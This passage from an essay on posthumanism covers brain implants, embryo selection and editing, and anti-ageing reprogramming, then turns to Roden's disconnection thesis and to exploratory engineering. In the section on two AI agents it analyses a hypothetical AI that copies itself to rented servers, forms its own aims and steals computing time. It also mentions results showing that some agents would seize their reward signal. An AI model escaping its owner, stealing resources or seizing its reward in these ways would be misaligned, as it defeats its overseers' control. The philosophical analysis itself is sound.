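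A faithful emulation of a person would have that person's memories, skills and faults. It would not be posthuman by most of Bostrom's tests until somebody changed it.

The simplest change would be speed. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Many copies could also run at once. Each copy of an engineer would have only that engineer's ability, but no human has ever existed as many copies. Altering the mind itself, for instance by enlarging its memory, would require more knowledge than copying it, just as an engineer can copy a circuit without understanding it but must understand it to redesign it safely.

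Healthspan, one of Bostrom's three capacities, might not require redesigning the copied brain. An unaltered copy that stayed active for 200 years could meet his test for it, if a simulated body can count as healthy.

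## Altering living people: implants, genes and ageing

Brain implants, genetic selection and treatments for ageing would change people's bodies, in some cases before birth. Each has produced results in people or animals, but nearly all of these results repair damage, whereas a posthuman in Bostrom's sense has to exceed the human maximum. For example, a brain implant has helped a paralysed man communicate about a third as fast as people normally talk, which is far below that maximum.

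### From attempted speech to text

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a computer. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a man with ALS used at home for 19 months. ALS kills the nerve cells that control muscles. He could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but few people could understand his speech. The system works in five steps:

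1. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, neurons there fire and the electrodes pick up the voltage spikes.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network trained on his earlier sentences converts those numbers into a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English, and for silence.
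4. Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits the sounds.
5. The computer shows the sentence and can read it aloud in an imitation of his voice before the illness.

The man also controls a cursor through the same electrodes. He imagines moving his right hand, and a second network converts the activity into a direction and speed.

He wrote almost two million words this way, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. With his earlier methods, a head-operated mouse and listeners trained to interpret his speech, he managed six or seven words a minute. But cables pass through his skin to a connector fixed to his skull, carers need about 20 minutes to set up the system, and its computers fill a cart that cannot leave the house.

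The decoder depends on commands meant for muscles, so it is far from reading minds. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a preliminary result that goes further, in which a Michigan woman's implant picked up words she only imagined saying.

### How many people have implants, and how fast they communicate

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has more participants than any other company developing these devices. It had 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

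Its rival Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading a mesh tube through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people received the first version. Synchron then paused the trial of its second version because of a faulty lead, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Paradromics, which made the Michigan woman's implant, has permission to recruit up to ten people. The three companies have together disclosed just over 40 recipients.

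The table compares the best published speeds with ordinary speech and typing. Half of the speeds come from two reviews, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Card and colleagues measured the speed of the implant used at home, and Mass General Brigham reports the slowest speed. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects Neuralink's own figures.

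| Method | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | – |
| Advanced typist | 120 | – |
| Speech implant, 2023, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 25% |
| Speech implant, 2023, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 24% |
| Speech implant used at home, 2026 | 56 | 3.5% in a test at 50 words per minute |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 | not reported |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | – |
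| Typing implant, attempted finger movements | up to 22 | 1.6% |

Speech implants have become much more accurate since 2023, but their top speed has not risen and is still half that of conversation.

Cursor control has come closer to the normal range. Researchers measure it in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one square from a grid of 196 conveys about 7.6 bits, so the 2.9 bits per second that Card and colleagues measured equals one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. On a grid with larger squares, the same man did better with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, than with his implant. Neuralink puts an ordinary mouse user at 8 to 10 bits per second and says several participants have reached this range and one has exceeded 10. If those figures are right, a person with an implant can control a cursor as well as an ordinary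 mouse user, though a skilled video-game player would probably still do better.

Safety is a bigger obstacle to implants for healthy people than for patients. In 2024 several electrode threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, and he lost control of his computer cursor until engineers changed the software. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept such a risk, but a healthy person who can already type quickly has much less to gain from an implant. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and seldom follow them for long enough. Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

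Paradromics (2026) says its technology is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities". The trials test only restoration, and none of the three companies has published a date for enhancement.

### Ten bits per second

Musk has described Neuralink's long-term purpose as a high-bandwidth link between people and AI, because fingers are too slow. The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that fingers are not the problem. An advanced typist produces two words, or about ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is

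2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Speaking at 160 words a minute gives about 13. By the same arithmetic, the man with ALS reaches a little under 5.

Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 / 5.5, or about 12 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards corresponds to 18 bits per second. The eyes gather roughly a billion bits per second, and nobody can explain why so little of this influences behaviour.

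If the brain sets the limit, a faster connection to a computer would not speed up communication. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

Their number is approximate, since their own survey includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. The limit could be several times higher than 10, depending on the task and on how researchers count predictable words. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a more basic uncertainty, because all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. The brain might contain a faster stream of plans, and only experiments can show how large it is. Jiang still expects strongly diminishing returns from adding electrodes, because a person has to recognise and approve a decoded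 thought before it counts as something they said, and that takes time however many there are.

Jiang also doubts that skills can be uploaded. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and thousands of hours of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not transfer that ability, though stimulation might help that person learn faster.

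The limit applies to how quickly people exchange information, not how well they think. A mathematician might need a year to find an idea that fits on one page, so an implant that improved memory or reasoning could be a large enhancement without speeding up communication. There is a little evidence that implants can improve memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, in a handful of epilepsy patients, using patterns based on each patient's own brain activity. The patients' scores on a memory test rose by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the gain may have been a partial repair, and nobody has shown that such a device can give a healthy person a better memory than the best natural ones.

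### Choosing among embryos

The genetic route begins with in vitro fertilisation, in which a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents choose the embryo with the best score. Companies in the United States already sell this service for disease risks, and some offer it for intelligence.

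Simple statistics give the expected gain over picking an embryo at random:

gain = σ × √R² × (1/√2) × E[largest of n]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of people's differences in the trait that the score predicts. The factor 1/√2 appears because brothers and sisters vary less than strangers do: only about half of the genetic variation lies within families. The last term is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. If R² is 5%, the gain is

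15 × 0.224 × 0.707 × 1.54 ≈ 3.65 IQ points

The R² has to come from comparisons within families. A score can predict differences between strangers partly because genes correlate with upbringing, but embryos of the same couple would have the same upbringing. Herasight, which sells embryo selection and so has an interest in a high figure, has reported one of the highest within-family figures for cognitive ability, about 16% after correcting for errors in the tests. This raises the gain from ten embryos to about 6.5 points.

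The last column of the table uses an R² of 50%, which corresponds to what Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed in a 2014 paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. This is close to the maximum possible for any score of this kind.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 16% | R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

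Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, and few couples get even ten that could lead to a birth. The expected gain is also only an average, so results vary between families. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) examined height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

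A gain of 6.5 points from selecting within a single batch would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106.5, which about a third of people already exceed. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which a laboratory turns cells from the best embryo into new eggs and sperm, makes another batch and chooses again. Ten rounds might add as much as 130 points, though they expected diminishing returns. This could produce an intellect outside the human range if the predictions remained accurate for people so different from those researchers had tested them on. But repeated selection depends on making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and so far biologists have bred only mice this way.

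### Editing many genes at once

Editing could in principle give an embryo any variant, including ones that neither parent has, which selection cannot do. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) modelled the effect of changing several variants in an embryo and found that around ten edits per disease could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases. In the model, the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease fell from about 5% to under 1%.

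Geneticists' model of these diseases explains why so few edits could greatly reduce risk. In the model, each person has a liability, the sum of many small risks, and becomes ill if it passes a threshold. Liability follows a bell curve across the population, so if 5% of people become ill, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If ten edits each lowered a child's liability by a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold would be 2.64 standard deviations above the average for children with those edits, and their risk would be 0.4%.

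The calculation assumes that scientists know which variants to change, and often they do not. Children tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a study can link a disease to a harmless neighbour of the variant that causes it. If only five of the ten edits hit a real cause, the risk falls to 1.6% instead. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell made this objection in a commentary in *Nature*, whose headline called embryo editing against disease "unsafe and unproven". Editing tools can also cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, and each extra edit adds to the chance of error.

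Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so an edit that protects against one disease may promote another. Visscher and colleagues discuss this problem, call such editing speculative, and expect it to become feasible within about three decades, a period that falls mostly after 2036.

Enhancement would be harder than preventing disease. Common variants linked to intelligence each make a very small difference. If a typical one added a fifth of an IQ point, raising IQ by 30 points would take 150 correct edits, and the result would still be well within the human range.

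The law is another barrier. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials of the practice. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he edited embryos that became three children. The edits were meant to make the children resistant to HIV, but did not reproduce the natural protective variant.

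Several American start-ups nevertheless want to develop embryo editing. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, and Manhattan Genomics began work in New York the same year. Both say they aim to prevent inherited disease, and both plan to start with laboratory research. Bootstrap Bio has been more open about its interest in enhancement.

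Even if one of them succeeded tomorrow, the child would have to grow up. A baby conceived this month would be nine years old at the end of 2036. Careful doctors would also want to see how the first children developed before treating many more, so each improvement to the method could take a decade or two to assess. AI can speed up the design of an edit but not a child's growth, so the genetic route cannot produce an adult posthuman in the near term.

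Editing the cells of living adults avoids this delay, and doctors already use it to treat some blood and liver diseases. The adult brain is a much harder target because an editing tool would have to reach billions of neurons, and because many of the genes that shape the brain's wiring act before adulthood.

### Making old cells younger

In 2006 the biologists Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. The process also removes many of the chemical marks that build up on DNA with age. But a heart cell that becomes a stem cell no longer beats, and stem cells in the wrong place form tumours. Researchers hope that partial reprogramming, which switches the genes on only briefly, will remove some signs of age from a cell without changing its type.

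The animal results are promising. In 2020 a team led by David Sinclair of Harvard used three of the four genes, leaving out one that promotes cancer, and restored some vision in old mice and in mice with a form of glaucoma. The company Rejuvenate Bio gave the same three genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived for a median of another 18.5 weeks, and untreated mice for another 8.9. The treatment therefore more than doubled their remaining life, but total lifespan rose by 7%, from about 133 to 142.5 weeks.

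Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, received FDA clearance in January 2026 for the first human trial. Its treatment, ER-100, is for people with glaucoma or with damage from a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. Doctors inject a harmless virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. The trial mainly tests safety, but researchers will also measure vision. The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and fairly isolated, doctors can look inside it, and patients have a second one. Success would count as restoration, since patients would recover some lost sight.

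Money is not the main constraint on ageing research. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion to study cell rejuvenation, and Retro Biosciences, which Altman funded, wants to add ten healthy years to human life. That would be a major medical achievement, but it would take the average person only into their nineties, well short of the longest life on record, that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 aged 122.

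### Whether radical life extension is plausible

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They define radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade, roughly the pace of the twentieth century. Life expectancy has been rising more slowly than that, and the rise has been slowing. They conclude that at most about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

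They reason from the fact that the risk of death doubles roughly every eight years after about age 30. Even halving the risk at every age would therefore delay death by only about eight years. Raising life expectancy from 84 to 110, a gain of 26 years, would take 3.25 such halvings, which means cutting the risk of death from all causes by about 90% at every adult age. Curing cancer alone would achieve a small part of this, because people saved from cancer at 85 soon die of something else.

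Critics point out that experts have proposed limits before. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy had risen steadily for 160 years, repeatedly passing supposed limits. Olshansky proposed a limit of about 85 in 1990, and Japanese women now live to 87 on average. But the average for Japanese men and women together is still about 84, and he predicted the recent slowdown.

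The better reply is that the 2024 paper makes an exception for treatments that markedly slow ageing itself, which is what reprogramming is meant to do. In the same simple model, if the most common age at death is 88 and a treatment from age 30 makes the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight, the most common age at death would rise to about 130. Extending the old trend cannot show whether such a treatment is possible.

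Drugs can alter ageing in animals to some extent. In a 2009 study at three American laboratories, the drug rapamycin extended the lives of the longest-lived mice by 9% in males and 14% in females, even though the mice began taking it at the equivalent of about 60 in human years. The same percentage gain would add roughly a decade to a human life, but the gain in people may well be smaller, because several treatments that greatly extend the lives of worms do much less in mice.

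Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years and perhaps double the human lifespan. AI could find more candidate treatments, but testing them would be slower, because the direct way to learn whether a drug extends life is to wait and see how long people live. Researchers hope to use "biological age", which they estimate from chemical marks on DNA, as a quicker measure, but nobody has shown that a treatment that lowers it also lengthens human life.

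Only someone who is already over 112 could pass Calment's age by the end of 2036. A younger person might by then have received a treatment that would keep them healthy to 150, and so have a posthuman healthspan in Bostrom's sense, but no one could yet confirm it. The eye trial will provide earlier evidence. If the treated eyes improve and stay free of tumours, companies will have good reason to try reprogramming in the liver or the skin. Tumours, or cells that stop working properly, would set the approach back by years.

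## Whether posthumanism is a technical programme or a philosophical idea

A treatment that kept someone healthy to 150 would make that person posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but many scholars who call themselves posthumanists have no interest in such treatments. These critical posthumanists question how Western thinkers have defined the human. Transhumanists recommend enhancement, while speculative posthumanists claim only that technology could turn people, or things that people make, into something no longer human. None of these positions is an engineering programme, though they make different assumptions about what engineers could do.

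### Critical posthumanism and transhumanism

Critical posthumanism comes mainly from literary and cultural theory. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traces how scientists after the Second World War came to treat information as separable from any physical body. She begins with Hans Moravec's idea of moving a mind into a computer, with a robot surgeon that destroys the brain as it reads it layer by layer. Hayles found this a nightmare and doubts that a mind could pass unchanged from a body to a machine. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), objects to an ideal of "Man" that in practice meant a healthy European male, and wants an ethics that gives more weight to other living things. Both write about people who already exist, and neither predicts a new kind of being.

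Hayles's doubt matters to engineers because, if a mind depends on its body, a map of the brain is not enough to copy the mind. The fly connectomes could not keep a simulated body upright, which is consistent with her view, but missing data about the neurons could explain that failure equally well.

People often confuse transhumanism with speculative posthumanism, which the philosopher David Roden has developed in most detail. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls this confusion an "egregious mistake". Transhumanists make the ethical claim that enhancing abilities such as intelligence or empathy is a good idea, while Roden makes the metaphysical claim that posthumans could exist, whether or not they would be better than people.

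### The disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) writes of "alteration" instead of enhancement because a change might remove one ability while adding another. His example is a group of beings who share rich thoughts directly, without words. They might lose language, and with it the kind of belief that a sentence can express, so it would be hard to say whether they were more or less capable than people.

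Roden introduces the "Wide Human" to describe what such beings would have left behind. It is the whole system of people and the things they have made or domesticated, including languages, legal codes, cities, computer networks, toothbrushes and pet pigs. The parts depend on one another. A financial market would stop without people, and people could not do long division without the written numerals that earlier generations passed on.

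A "wide descendant" is anything that a technical process produces from some part of this system, or from an earlier wide descendant. It could be a gene-edited child, an uploaded mind, a synthetic organism or an AI. It is posthuman if and only if one of these is true:

1. It has stopped belonging to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
2. It is a wide descendant of something that has.

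An entity belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on that system to keep functioning and contributes to it. To leave, it has to become able to function and reproduce outside the system, which Roden calls going "feral". Only agents can do this, since otherwise a discarded phone would count as posthuman. In his sense, an agent needs only "functional autonomy", the ability to keep itself going by using its surroundings and to acquire purposes that people did not set.

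### Why neither intelligence nor consciousness is the test

An earlier version of the thesis, in Roden's 2011 *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, defined disconnection as a state in which people could not understand posthumans' thoughts or weigh their values. By 2013 Roden had made independence the test instead. This was an improvement, because whether people can understand posthumans depends partly on the people's own abilities. The technology that created posthumans might also create interpreters who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

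Roden also wanted to avoid claiming that humans have an essence, such as rationality, that posthumans would lack. Biologists explain how species differ without one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had suggested a biological test, under which posthumans would be a population unable to breed with ordinary people. Roden replied that biologists can already move genes between species, and that the test makes no sense for machines.

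Independence leaves a being's inner nature open. A posthuman might have experiences without any sense of being a self. It might even be less capable than a person, though Roden thinks such a being would be unlikely to manage on its own. His test therefore gives very different results from Bostrom's:

| Case | Posthuman for Bostrom | Posthuman for Roden |
|---|---|---|
| A person still vigorous at 170 | Yes | No |
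| A superintelligence that a company powers and repairs | Yes, if it counts as a being | No |
| Machines of modest ability that mine, build and repair for themselves, with their own aims | No | Yes |

### Two AI agents

The agent that started a newsletter business in Mollick's experiment is part of the Wide Human because Mollick gave it a goal, a company runs its chips, and other people keep the power stations working. Roden gave the same reason in 2013 for not counting AI as posthuman at that time. People had to build, maintain and power it. A far more intelligent agent that depended on people in the same way would not be posthuman in his sense either.

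Suppose instead that an agent copied itself to rented servers, developed its own aims and paid its bills by selling software. It would have escaped its owner but would still need the electricity grid, chip factories and customers. Because it would depend on the human system and contribute to it, it would still be part of that system, as a runaway who finds a job in another town is still part of society.

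An agent that stole its computing time would be harder to classify. It would contribute nothing, so it would fail half of Roden's condition for belonging. But it could not survive without human industry, so it would not have gone feral either. A city rat is in a similar position. Roden accepts that disconnection can be partial, which covers such cases but leaves the boundary unclear.

Full independence would require machines that could mine ore, make chips, generate power and repair one another. Robots in 2026 cannot yet reliably do varied work in an unfamiliar kitchen, let alone run a chip factory. By this test, a posthuman AI would probably arrive later than a superintelligent one, unless the superintelligence could build its own industry very quickly.

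### Why Roden thinks nobody can describe posthumans in advance

Roden argues that disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could work out the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. He compares it to the work of George Boole and Gottlob Frege, whose nineteenth-century formal languages later shaped computer programming, although nobody at the time could have predicted the computer industry from them. Once one disconnection had happened, though, people could learn from it and predict others of the same kind.

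Roden argues that people have a duty to judge the results of their technology but cannot judge posthumans until some exist, so they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. An extreme precautionary principle that forbids anything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly every technology, and even giving one up. A milder principle requires some evidence of harm before forbidding a technology, but he thinks this evidence would appear only when disconnection was already close.

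But people can still know something about posthumans. Any agent needs energy and materials, and a conventional computer at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat for each bit it erases, whoever designed it. People can also study partly independent systems whose power supply they still control. Making a fully independent system to satisfy curiosity is unusually risky, because its makers might be unable to undo the result.

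### Objections to the thesis

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the clarity of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* but finds that it does not sufficiently separate agency from moral agency. A being could pursue goals without being able to recognise right and wrong. The reviewer also objects that Roden treats morality mainly as reflection on principles, which leaves out motivation and emotion. These objections do not damage his definition, since a posthuman needs only minimal agency, but they weaken any hope that better reasoning would make posthumans behave better. The reviewer is surprised that a book with such disquieting arguments ends optimistically.

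Daryl Wennemann, another philosopher, defines posthumans much more narrowly. He holds that a true agent is a person, who can respond to reasons and share norms with a community. If so, posthumans would be social and probably use language, however strange their bodies. Roden replies with an imaginary "hyperplastic" agent that can rewrite any part of itself. If nobody can deduce beliefs from physical facts, such an agent could not predict what it would believe after each change, so it would have no use for the idea of belief. Other people could not interpret it by its beliefs and desires either. Roden admits that hyperplastic agents may be impossible in a world like ours, so the example challenges Wennemann's definition but does not show that a real agent could fall outside it.

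The example also raises a problem for Roden, because people who failed to recognise a posthuman as an agent could not tell when disconnection had happened. He concedes that his thesis gives no criteria for telling. This makes the thesis hard to test, which is a serious weakness, though less so in ordinary cases, where engineers could check whether a machine needed the grid.

The definition may also include too much. An engineered bacterium that escaped from a laboratory and thrived because of its new genes would maintain itself and reproduce without human help. Roden's later phrase "powerful nonhuman agents" presumably excludes it, but he does not specify how powerful an agent must be.

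### From possible to feasible

Roden's central claim is that posthumans are possible, but he warns against assuming that a conceivable route to them is feasible. He regards a working prototype as the only sure proof that people can build a technology that breaks no physical law, such as a fusion reactor. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks calculation can establish something useful much earlier, and he calls this method exploratory engineering.

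An exploratory engineer uses only well-tested physics to design a device that nobody can yet make. The appendix to Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), quoted at length in Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, gives the goal as a lower limit on what such devices could do. Drexler rejects any design that breaks the second law of thermodynamics or needs a material stronger than any physicists know or can describe. *Theoretical Applied Science*, which explains the method under another name, also excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and better long-range weather forecasts, because they would need a scientific breakthrough.

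Spaceflight is the standard example. By 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although, as Fourmilab notes, he had no idea how to build the engines or fuel tanks. His equation gives the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its mass once the fuel has gone:

starting mass / final mass = e<sup>Δv / u</sup>

Here Δv is the change in speed the rocket needs, and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and the exhaust of a good hydrogen engine leaves at about 4.4. The ratio is about 8.5, so 12% of the starting mass remains for engines, tanks and cargo. If engines and tanks take 10%, the cargo is under 2%. Splitting the change in speed equally between two stages, with the same 10% for each, raises the cargo to about 6%.

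Engineers could do this calculation, and in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler points out that they could also estimate the weight and strength of large aluminium structures before anyone could make them. The calculation showed that orbital flight was physically possible, but not how to stop an engine exploding. The first satellite flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and a hydrogen-fuelled upper stage first flew successfully in 1963.

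Drexler applied the method to factories that would build products atom by atom. His critics accept that living cells prove molecular machines can work, but point out that these machines are floppy and rely on constant random motion, unlike the stiff gears and arms in his designs. In 2006 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rate of such manufacturing. Phoenix, who worked for an organisation that promoted the technology, replies that scientists who cannot find a specific error should say "I don't know". That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the idea impossible, but it gives no reason to expect that such a factory will be built.

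AI developed in almost the opposite order, and engineers now have working partial versions of AGI without a theory of the complete one. Theorists do study an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every universe a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Communications of the ACM's *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* explains that nobody can run AIXI itself, but that mathematicians have used related models to prove that some kinds of agent would seize control of their own reward signal. These results could warn designers about a danger, but they don't show how to build the agent. Engineers also have no counterpart to Tsiolkovsky's equation for calculating how able today's models will become with a given amount of computing power.

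### From feasible to soon

We can know that a design is sound without knowing when it will be built. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, agrees that physical law permits advanced nanotechnology but finds no argument for its sudden arrival. He warns readers not to "confuse a clear vision with a short distance". He guessed that engineers had covered 10% to 30% of the distance in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his percentages give about 60 to 240 years. One reader answered that intelligent machines could do the remaining work much faster. They might, but then the forecast for nanotechnology depends on a forecast for AI, as does the forecast for emulating a human brain.

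In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. He reports that the speed at which paralysed patients could spell had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, or about one word a minute. According to the minutes, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

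The date for reaching 160 words a minute depends almost entirely on what "a similar rate" means. It would be about 2013 if speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but about 2675 if speed kept rising by the same number of bits each year. Neither projection was a good guide, since the fastest speech implant had reached 78 words a minute by 2023, with a quarter of the words wrong.

Nordmann's deeper objection was that faster spelling was not a step towards transmitting thoughts, because nobody knew whether a thought was something a device could find in one person's brain. So far the evidence mostly supports him, because the implants that work well decode commands meant for muscles. But the workshop was right that large gains were coming, because patients could communicate much faster without mind-reading.

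### Whether remote possibilities deserve attention now

Nordmann calls this error the "if and then" syndrome. A writer begins with "if this technology ever existed" and ends with a consequence that demands attention today, having dropped the "if". In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might resemble murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. The accusation of complicity is Nordmann's own extreme version of the argument. Aubrey de Grey, the campaigner against ageing whom he quotes, said only that he saw no difference between preventing deaths through medicine and preventing them by defeating ageing.

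Nordmann thinks such arguments waste ethical concern, which is scarce. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which can alter a patient's mood as soon as it is switched on. He accepts fanciful cases as thought experiments, because philosophers can learn from them without believing them, but he objects to presenting them as foresight.

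The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a red herring. Ethicists should concentrate on what matters most, and a sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely. If they had to ignore everything speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance on where their research might lead. Her standard implies roughly that early work is worthwhile when

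p × L × r > c

where p is the probability of the outcome, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the work would prevent, and c is the cost of the work. For a 1% chance of losing a trillion dollars, work that would prevent a thousandth of the loss is worth up to $10 million. If the true chance is a hundred times smaller, it is worth only $100,000. Nordmann's complaint therefore still has force, because a vivid scenario supplies a large L but no evidence about p or r.

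Gene editing is a good example of useful speculation. In 1997 a European treaty, the Oviedo Convention, prohibited deliberate changes to the genes that a person's descendants would inherit. The first gene-edited children were born 21 years later, in China, which the treaty did not bind. The drafters could not have known how embryo editing would work, but they had some evidence to go on, since scientists had been altering the inherited genes of mice since the early 1980s.

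Armin Grunwald, who studies the effects of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would call it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends such speculation more warmly because it can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. Both positions are compatible with Nordmann's demand that nobody present a thought experiment as a forecast.

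Nordmann's position is hardest to defend on human-level AI, an example he chose himself. He criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without it was "making a big assumption". Nordmann compared this with the reasoning of creationists, who argue that because biologists cannot prove evolution beyond all doubt, creationism deserves a place beside it. He called the prospect of such AI "incredible". He had a point about the evidence at the time, because nobody had a method that was clearly leading to general ability. But Bostrom had asked readers only to consider the possibility, not to expect it soon, and twenty years later AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ethicists who had waited for the technology to arrive would have had very little time to prepare.
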